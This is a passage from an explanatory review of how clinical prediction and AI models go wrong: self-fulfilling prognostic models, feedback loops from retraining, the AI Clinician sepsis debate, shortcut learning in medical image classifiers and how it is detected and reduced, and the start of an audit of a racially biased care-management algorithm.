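- the new policy introduces a treatment that hurts: π₀(x) = 0, π_f(x) = 1 and p(Y₁ = 1 | x) < p(Y₀ = 1 | x).

When Y = 1 is bad, the inequalities between Y₁ and Y₀ reverse. Neither proposition depends on how accurate the model was on old data, so a high AUC on past patients doesn't rule out harm, even if other hospitals have confirmed it.

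Together the propositions let someone who knows the old policy work out from the AUC whether a model helped or hurt.

| What the model predicts, and whom the hospital now treats | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; treat those likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome; treat those likely to have it | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
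| A bad outcome; treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Radiotherapy belongs in the first row. The last row includes the common and welcome case of a hospital starting to give an effective drug to people at high risk. Suppose two groups of equal size have heart attack rates of 30% and 10%, and the drug cuts the higher rate to 15%. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two rates are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though treatment guided by the model had halved heart attacks in the high-risk group.

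Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran the calculation over a grid of plausible values, keeping only treatments that help on average. They found harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme treatment effects, and in some the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so their results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in hospitals.

### Why monitoring could catch the asthma error

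The pneumonia model belongs in the third row because it predicted death, every patient in its records had received hospital care, and the plan was to admit only those at high risk. In that row, harm lowers the AUC. In the invented asthma example, deaths among asthmatics rise from 5% to 20% when hospitals send them home, while 11% of other patients die. The model still ranks asthmatics as the safer group, although they are now more likely to die. If the two groups are the same size, the AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

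The model harmed patients in both cases, but only the asthmatics' deaths count as prediction errors, because the model had predicted that they would do well. It had predicted that the patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, so their deaths count as correct predictions.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the asthma case, because it requires the old policy to have treated all patients alike, and the asthmatics had apparently received more intensive care than the others. The fall in the AUC still follows directly from the death rates, but it would be much smaller in practice. With nine other patients for every asthmatic, the AUC falls from 0.53 to 0.46, and the dozens of other features in a real model would shrink the change further. A hospital would also see the fall only after patients had died.

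### A model that stays calibrated has changed nothing

A calibration check would reveal the problem with the radiotherapy model, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive after the change. However, researchers check calibration much less often than the AUC, and calibration is also difficult to interpret.

For each group, the change in outcomes is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment:

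p_f(Y = 1 | x) − p₀(Y = 1 | x) = [π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [p(Y₁ = 1 | x) − p(Y₀ = 1 | x)]

For fast-growing tumours this is (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2. A model that was calibrated on the old data predicts p₀(Y = 1 | x), so it stays calibrated only if the product is zero for every group. The product is zero for a group if the hospital treats that group as before, or if the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome. So if a model is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. Because a model that saves lives does change that outcome, a hospital that requires stable calibration will reject every such model.

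Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions, but this seems too strong. Their theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, and a model can be useful in other ways. If the radiotherapy hospital had done the opposite and treated only the fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 55%, the AUC and calibration would not have changed, and 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. Sparing patients those side effects was the hospital's original aim.

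A loss of calibration can also have several causes. Survival will fall below the prediction if the model has harmed patients, if sicker patients start to arrive, or if some other part of their care gets worse. The same problem affects any comparison of outcomes before and after launch, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial. They suggest using their own table only to work out afterwards whether a model that skipped proper testing did harm, not for routine monitoring. They also observe that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance, which the paper's results show is insufficient.

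### How much depends on the simple setting

Real hospitals are very different from this setting. Models use many features, doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and few people apply a cut-off mechanically. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge these differences and leave the more complicated settings to future work.

One believable counterexample is enough to show that a good AUC doesn't guarantee safety, and the radiotherapy case is believable. But using the table to diagnose harm relies on every assumption. For example, if the share of fast-growing tumours drops from half to a fifth and the hospital goes on treating everyone, the AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.60. Someone using the table would conclude that the model had helped, even though nobody's care had changed.

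Doctors who ignore the score reduce the harm but may not remove it. If they ignore it at random half the time, 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, overall survival is 50% and the AUC is 0.70. Overall survival and the AUC each move half as far as when doctors always follow the score, in the same directions. Doctors could avoid most of the harm by ignoring the score selectively and still treating the patients who benefit most. But they would already have to know that fast-growing tumours respond better to treatment, which the model left out.

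### Retraining on data that the model has altered

Hospitals often respond to a drop in performance by retraining the model on recent patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical case, a model built on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO when the predicted chance is below 10%, so from 2020 to 2025 such patients go without it and die. The model retrained on those years predicts 0%. If ECMO had improved, the hospital would never find out, because it had stopped using the machine on these patients.

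If the calibration check in the radiotherapy example showed 20% survival where the model predicted 40%, an engineer might simply correct the prediction to 20%. The model would be calibrated again, but the lower prediction would make the case for withholding treatment look even stronger.

Retraining a model after its warnings have helped patients can also introduce errors. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warnings look like false alarms. A model retrained on those records could rate such patients as low risk. The asthma example also involved hidden treatment, but here the model's own warnings prompted it. In the heart attack example, suppose doctors give the drug to anyone with a risk above 20%. The retrained model puts the high-risk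 group at 15%, doctors stop the drug, and the rate goes back to 30%.

One possible repair is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or to look for patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses both and acknowledges that the first leaves less data to learn from. The second is also flawed, because doctors who treat a patient despite a poor prediction probably have a reason to think that patient is different. Another repair is to withhold the recommended treatment from some patients, so that the model's advice doesn't affect their outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats this as an ethical dilemma, because those patients would miss care that the hospital believes will help them. With ECMO, by contrast, the only way to get data unaffected by the rule is to give a scarce and risky treatment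 to patients whom it excludes.

The records alone cannot show whether the rule was right, because they look the same for patients who would have died even with ECMO and patients who would have lived with it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the prophecy "operative" in the first case, because acting on it changes only how the outcome came about, and "transformative" in the second, because acting on it changes the outcome itself.

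### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend an alternative called prediction under intervention, in which the model estimates what would happen to a patient under each available treatment. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, it would estimate a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. For a patient with a slow-growing tumour, it would estimate 70% either way. The hospital could then see that radiotherapy improves survival only for the patients with the worse outlook, by 20 percentage points.

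The same predicted risk can call for opposite decisions. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, while another patient at equally high risk may benefit from it. Organ allocation raises a similar choice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes one approach to allocating livers that gives priority to patients who would die soonest without a transplant. Another predicts each patient's survival with no transplant, an immediate transplant and a delayed one, which also shows how much each patient stands to gain.

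A randomised trial is the best source of data for such a model. Developers who have only patient records must correct for how doctors chose whom to treat. One method, inverse probability weighting, estimates how likely each patient was to receive the treatment they got and counts the unlikely cases more heavily. If doctors treated 80% of strong patients and 20% of frail ones, each treated strong patient counts 1.25 times and each treated frail patient five times. The treated group then has the same mix of strong and frail patients as the whole hospital. The developers weight the untreated group in the same way.

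The method needs complete records, and no weighting can correct for frailty that a doctor noticed as a patient walked into the room but never wrote down. Health records reflect many such judgements without stating them. Chen and colleagues cite a large study of laboratory tests in which facts about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. Doctors evidently ordered tests partly because of something they knew, but they often don't record the reasons for their decisions.

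Each kind of patient must also have sometimes received each treatment. The radiotherapy hospital fails this condition because it treated everyone. Its records include no untreated patients with fast-growing tumours, so no method could estimate the 20% figure from them. The old policy of treating everyone keeps the theorem simple, but it also prevents the hospital from learning the remedy from its own data. Hospitals with more varied practice have data on both treated and untreated patients, but they have to account for why doctors treated some and not others.

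Trials avoid the second problem only for the people they admit. Chen and colleagues report an estimate that 94% of adults with asthma would have been ineligible for the trials that shaped asthma treatment. Testing the finished model is also difficult. A good score on past patients shows that it can predict outcomes under the old policy, but it is meant to predict them under a new one.

### The AI Clinician

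Some programs also recommend treatments. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known of these, the AI Clinician. Patients with sepsis often need fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors don't agree on the best doses, and evidence suggests that current practice harms some patients.

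The program used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which sequence of actions brings the greatest reward. Its training data came from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 "states", based on measurements such as heart rate and blood tests. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 if the patient survived to 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The program used the records to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, then chose the actions with the highest expected reward.

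Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that in 98% of cases the system "matched or was better than" the human doctors' decision. This was an estimate from old records, because no doctor had followed the system's advice. The researchers gave the most weight to patients whose doctors had happened to choose the doses the system would have recommended. This technique, called importance sampling, is a fair test only if those patients are comparable with the patients who were treated differently.

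*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out a reason for doubt in the original paper's results. The original researchers had also scored a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone, and in most of the 500 runs this policy scored higher than the real doctors' treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the comparison was meaningless because scoring the no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician had benefited in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, and a program biased towards healthy patients would have recommended no drugs. This is a good answer to the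 charge that the program had learned to avoid treating people, but it does little to defend the 98%, because a measure that can rank no treatment above real care by comparing different patients is weak evidence for any policy.

Their other evidence has similar limits. They simulated 2.5 million patients with the program's estimates and got a death rate of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the doses that doctors had used, so the close match again shows good calibration under the old policy. They also showed that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, the program recommended a treatment that few similar patients had received.

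Some of Jeter and colleagues' claims went too far. They built their own version of Komorowski and colleagues' model from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and showed one patient for whom it advised no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that a different model's advice for a single patient proves little about their own model.

The criticism of the four-hour blocks was stronger, because within four hours a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor and the pressure can recover. The summary of that block may then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and a program could learn from it to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial trade-off. A later study, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement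 Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026), got its best overall results with blocks of one and two hours.

Researchers can test a policy on simulated patients to check whether the estimate from records was right. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) did this with a diabetes simulator and a simple navigation task. Training on fixed time blocks made the programs perform significantly worse when they had to act, and the standard estimates from records could miss the decline. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* concludes that such estimates could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early.

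Newer sepsis programs still depend on old records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its program agreed with the doctors, alongside measures of policy quality and safety. Agreement is reassuring, but a program that copied doctors exactly would score perfectly without changing any patient's treatment. *Precision medicine in sepsis* points out that the early finding that fewer patients died when doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's is no better evidence of benefit. Doctors may depart from the usual doses when a patient is already doing badly.

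Moving the AI Clinician to another part of the hospital raises further problems. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes a study of whether the program could work in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% had received no treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues never claimed that the system was ready for patients, and wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near" ready to recommend doses directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues examined it against four hazards that they had defined for sepsis treatment. Such a check can catch dangerous advice but can't show that the remaining advice saves lives. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registry entry, the investigators then showed the system's output to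 off-duty doctors in "shadow mode", and planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. They do not appear to have published results on whether patients there did better.

Doctors can reject bad advice, but sepsis makes that unusually hard. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* notes that there is arguably no agreed right answer on doses. A system that improves on current practice must sometimes disagree with the doctors who use it, and they may have no way to tell whether its advice is an improvement or a danger to the patient.

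## Experiments on image models that learned the wrong cue

Images are easier to experiment on than treatment decisions, because nobody can repeat a sepsis patient's night in intensive care with different doses. A researcher can, however, photograph the same mole with and without ink on the surrounding skin. If the model's answer changes, the ink is almost certainly the reason. Experiments like this have shown directly that some medical image models rely on shortcuts.

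### How a shortcut forms

Most of these models are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters and turn the result into a probability. DenseNet-121, which several of the experiments used, has almost seven million adjustable numbers. It has no built-in definition of a lung. Any difference between the "disease" and "no disease" images helps it match the labels, whether that difference is a cloudy patch in the lung or the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right.

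A cue can become a shortcut when it appears more often in training images with the disease than in those without it. A metal "L" is especially easy for a model to learn because it looks much the same on every X-ray, while pneumonia's appearance varies.

As with the rulers in the skin-cancer photographs, a test on images held back from the same collection can't expose the problem, though it can expose ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training images and does badly on the ones held back.

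### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

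With rates that far apart, a program can do well without examining the lungs. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, because identifying the hospital no longer helped. On images from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

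The network trained on pooled data did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained at a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. But a developer would have published the 0.931 figure, which was far too high.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

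| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on the balanced set scored worst at the home hospitals and best in Indiana, so a developer with no images from Indiana would have rejected the model that did best there. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the ranking in the last column is uncertain. The drop in score from the home hospitals to Indiana is firmer evidence, because it was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets but not for the balanced one.

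The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens made this easy, but covering them would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough for the network to assign NIH a probability of at least 95%. Differences in scanner settings or image compression could explain this.

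Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network told Mount Sinai's ward X-rays apart from its emergency department X-rays without a mistake in 6,254 images. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only later, when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the make of scanner to help predict it.

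### Ink on the skin

Zech's team built its networks for research, but Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma detector that already had European approval as a medical device. It had been trained on more than 120,000 images. The team photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks in gentian violet, an ink that surgeons use on skin, then cropped the photographs to remove the ink.

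The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink, 58 with ink, and 3 after cropping. The AUC changed much less, falling from 0.969 to 0.922 with ink, because raising every score by a similar amount mostly preserves the ranking but pushes many harmless moles over the cut-off.

The likely cause is that doctors had marked more of the melanomas than of the harmless moles in the training photographs. Winkler and colleagues raise this possibility. Cropped photographs also gave better results than photographs of unmarked skin, so something else in the wider picture may have misled the network too, or the closer view may have helped.

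These errors were at least on the cautious side, since an unnecessary biopsy usually does less harm than a missed melanoma. But the same association could also give an unmarked melanoma too low a score. With only 23 melanomas, the experiment was too small to measure that effect. The network missed one of them without ink and none with it.

### Collapsed lungs with the drain already in

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is obvious on an X-ray, but the air can be very hard to see.

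*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray network, trained on the NIH images. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases the network had missed had no chest drain, and then sorted all the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. Drains were visible in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC of 0.87 matched the published result and did not show this difference.

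**The model is most likely to miss a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in patients who have not been treated.** When a patient arrives short of breath and has an X-ray, nobody has inserted a drain yet because nobody has found the collapsed lung, which the model is meant to find. The model does very well once a doctor has made the diagnosis and put the drain in, but by then its answer is useless. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, the patients in most danger could end up at the back of the queue.

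The drain is also a case of label leakage, much like the antibiotics in the sepsis model.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because the cases without a drain may be harder to see. Doctors sometimes leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. Across two collections of X-rays, the model was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present. This held for men and women, and even for patients labelled as having no pneumothorax.

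Testing the model at another hospital might not reveal the fault, because other hospitals use chest drains too. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models with this kind of shortcut "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

### COVID-19 models and their two sources of images

Early in the pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on X-rays had few positive images. Many took their positives from one source and their negatives from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe this as close to "worst-case confounding".

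The researchers rebuilt a typical training set, with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from the same source and badly on others, although the researchers had expected these images to make a safer training set because the positives and negatives came from the same region.

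The gap could have arisen because some of the Spanish patients had the virus but normal-looking lungs, and no X-ray model could detect those cases. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted as positive only the X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. It also remained with simpler networks.

The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

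### Two machines of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied a cue that is much harder to see than a chest drain or a metal token. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the resulting sound waves, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The team had calf scans of 295 people, taken on two machines of the same model. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs).

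Each machine left its own pattern of noise, partly because of faulty sensors. The researchers corrected the images, and the visible differences mostly disappeared, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0, or an AUC of 0.98 from a patch of tissue three millimetres square. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

The researchers then varied how strongly the machine used was linked to disease in the training scans. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the link is perfect. If half the people are sick and each of the two machines scanned half the people, a φ of 0.5 means that one machine scanned 75% of the sick people and 25% of the healthy ones.

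Networks trained without a link between diagnosis and machine performed about equally well on every test set. Those trained at φ = −0.5 did well only when the test scans had the same link or a stronger one, and their AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. Bias was already visible at a strength of 0.25, a split of only 62.5% to 37.5%, which a small study could end up with by accident. With a perfect link, the diagnosis depended entirely on the machine.

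The bias grew as the researchers strengthened the link, which is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. The result also undermines the common assumption that researchers can safely pool scans from identical machines. But the two machines were different versions of the same model, and machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

### Large pretrained models and chatbots

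Many of these experiments used DenseNet-121, a network design from the 2010s. Newer designs seem to have the same problem, since Bender and colleagues repeated their experiment with a transformer, a more recent type of network, and got the same pattern. Developers now often start with a large model already trained on a huge collection of images, and train only a small classifier on top. A shortcut in the large model could then spread to every classifier that uses the model.

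In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of patients' sex, age and race in seven pretrained models. Each model converts an X-ray into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers ran 13 detection methods on the embeddings of 2,000 chest X-rays. Between six and eight of the methods gave a positive result for sex, but three of the 13 also give positive results on artificial data that contains no such information. Without those three, the count was between three and five out of ten, and only two or three on a second collection of X-rays. This weakens the evidence that the embeddings encode sex, and the results don't show that a diagnosis based on the embeddings would use it.

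There is less evidence about multimodal chatbots, which accept images as well as text. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models with good average accuracy on chest X-rays can fail badly on particular findings. To rule out bad labels as the cause, the researchers repeated the main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. They didn't insert or remove a cue, so it's unclear whether the models relied on shortcuts or simply couldn't detect those findings.

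### How researchers find shortcuts, and what they miss

**Testing at new sites** can reveal cues that change from place to place, such as metal tokens, but it misses cues that are the same everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could recognise a patient's sex about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both, a model could use sex to gain accuracy at both without detecting any disease. A drop in performance at a new site also doesn't prove that a misleading cue caused it, because labels and patients differ between hospitals too.

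**Splitting the results by a suspected cue** exposed the problem with drains, but only after a radiologist had noticed the pattern and labelled the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automated some of this work by grouping the pneumothorax images by how similarly the network represented them, then comparing error rates between groups. In the group with many errors, 17% of the patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The same method failed to separate the important groups in a set of limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting by recorded attributes can't reveal faults linked to properties of the image signal, because hospitals don't record those properties.

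**Inserting or removing the cue**, as in the ink and marker experiments, gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but researchers have to think of the cue first. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to screen data for several possible cues, using a separate detector for each property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can tell positive images from negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The method found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 collection, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It can't rule out shortcuts based on properties for which nobody has built a detector.

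Researchers can also test a model by removing the disease from its images and leaving everything else. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, did this with a model for pancreatic cancer. They deleted the pancreas from the CT scans, so a model that relied only on signs of cancer in the pancreas should do no better than guessing. They also tried images containing only scanner noise. The tests showed that their model relied on spurious correlations, as one would expect when the healthy scans and the cancer scans came from different makes of scanner. Deleting the organ lets researchers test for misleading cues without guessing them in advance, but it would miss a cue inside the organ and could wrongly flag a model that detected how a tumour distorts the tissue around it.

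**Heat maps** colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. DeGrave's maps highlighted markers and the corners of the picture. In the photoacoustic experiment, the bright areas moved away from the relevant tissue as the link between machine and disease grew stronger. But a heat map shows only location, so if it highlights a lung, the model may have responded to disease or to the way a particular scanner renders lungs. Joseph Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that an AI system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many images.

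**Generated counterfactual images** show what would have to change in an X-ray for the model to change its prediction. A second network redraws a healthy X-ray as if the patient had the disease, and a person compares the two versions. In the COVID-19 study, the redrawn lungs became cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but the network also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. The second network might draw differences that the diagnostic model ignores, so DeGrave's team confirmed that the redrawn images reversed the model's predictions.

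Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, built a similar system with 515,704 chest X-rays. It added drains, wires and catheters to the X-rays of patients who had none. Three radiologists then checked real X-rays and found these objects in about 82% of those labelled with heart failure, 42% of those with fluid around the lung and 17% of those with a pneumothorax. The last figure, from 30 Spanish images, is far below the 80% in the NIH data. A model may therefore be much more likely to learn the drain shortcut from some collections than from others.

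**Probing** tests whether a cue is present in a model's internal numbers, typically by training a simple classifier to predict the cue from them. It can't show whether the model uses the cue. In the photoacoustic experiment, the early layers of networks trained without a link still contained plenty of information about the machine, yet the networks treated patients from both machines about equally.

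### Attempts to remove the shortcut

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several remedies on two tasks. In one, the model had to find pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the misleading cue was the patient's sex. In the other, it had to find drusen (small deposits in the retina), and the cue was a pattern the researchers had added to the scans. The cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, and the researchers reversed this link for the hardest test.

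Rebalancing, the simplest remedy, repeats the rare images, such as those of the sex that seldom has the disease in the training data, until the cue no longer predicts the label. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict the cue, and penalises the main network whenever the second classifier succeeds. Feature separation stores information about the disease and the cue in separate sets of numbers and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Müller and Berens measured that dependence in several ways, including distance correlation and mutual information.

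| Method | Effusion, standard test (AUC) | Effusion, link reversed (AUC) | Drusen, link reversed (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Separation by distance correlation, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

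Without any correction, the effusion model did slightly worse than guessing when the link was reversed. Rebalancing alone restored most of the lost performance. Müller and Berens recommend combining it with feature separation, but on the effusion task the combination was no better than rebalancing alone, within the margin of error. The combination did better on the retinal scans, where the cue was artificial. Separation by mutual information worked well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing.

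Separation also made a patient's sex harder to detect from the effusion model's disease features, which could be an advantage if somebody reuses those features for another task. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still identify sex from the features 67% of the time. Adding separation by distance correlation lowered this to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Group-wise training (Group DRO) divides the training images into groups, such as pneumothorax with and without a drain, and concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst. It looks well suited to the drain problem, but Müller and Berens describe it without including it in their comparison.

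All these remedies require someone to know what the cue is and, in most cases, to label it. They also need some images that break the pattern. If every positive X-ray comes from one source and every negative from another, rebalancing has no such images to repeat. A model that stops using one shortcut may also start using another.

Better data would prevent some of these errors. DeGrave's team recommends collecting and processing training images in the same way as the images the model will receive in use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents software that checks a collection before training and flags images for a person to review. The paper also warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. Bender's team balanced its data by discarding scans, which produced fair models but left fewer examples to train on.

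### How much of this has reached patients

These experiments show that particular models relied on particular cues under conditions the researchers chose. A 95% link is a severe test, and nobody knows how many commercial training sets contain a link that strong. Real data can be even worse, as in the COVID-19 collections.

Evidence about products in use is scarce. The melanoma detector was approved for sale, but the experiment tested it on photographs and did not follow any patients. The drain result comes from a research copy of CheXNet. At least one of the COVID-19 models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Doctors had a laboratory test for the virus and little reason to rely on an X-ray.

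A radiologist who reads the same X-ray as a flawed model may spot a pneumothorax that the model missed. Experiments on clinicians can test whether they do catch such errors, and product recalls are a separate source of evidence. But a hospital can check whether a pneumothorax detector relies on chest drains without waiting for either, by testing it only on X-rays taken before treatment, with a radiologist's reading as the label.

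## Audits of algorithms already used in hospitals and health systems

Outsiders have examined several algorithms that health systems were already using to decide which patients to give extra nursing care, flag for possible sepsis, or offer a donated liver. The nursing-care algorithm used a proxy label. The sepsis model had label leakage and a flawed label. The liver score also used a proxy label, and it combined formulas fitted to two different groups of patients.

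### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. This care is expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such algorithms score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for a care programme, and asked doctors to consider it for other patients above the 55th percentile.

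The algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. If it worked equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally ill on average:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

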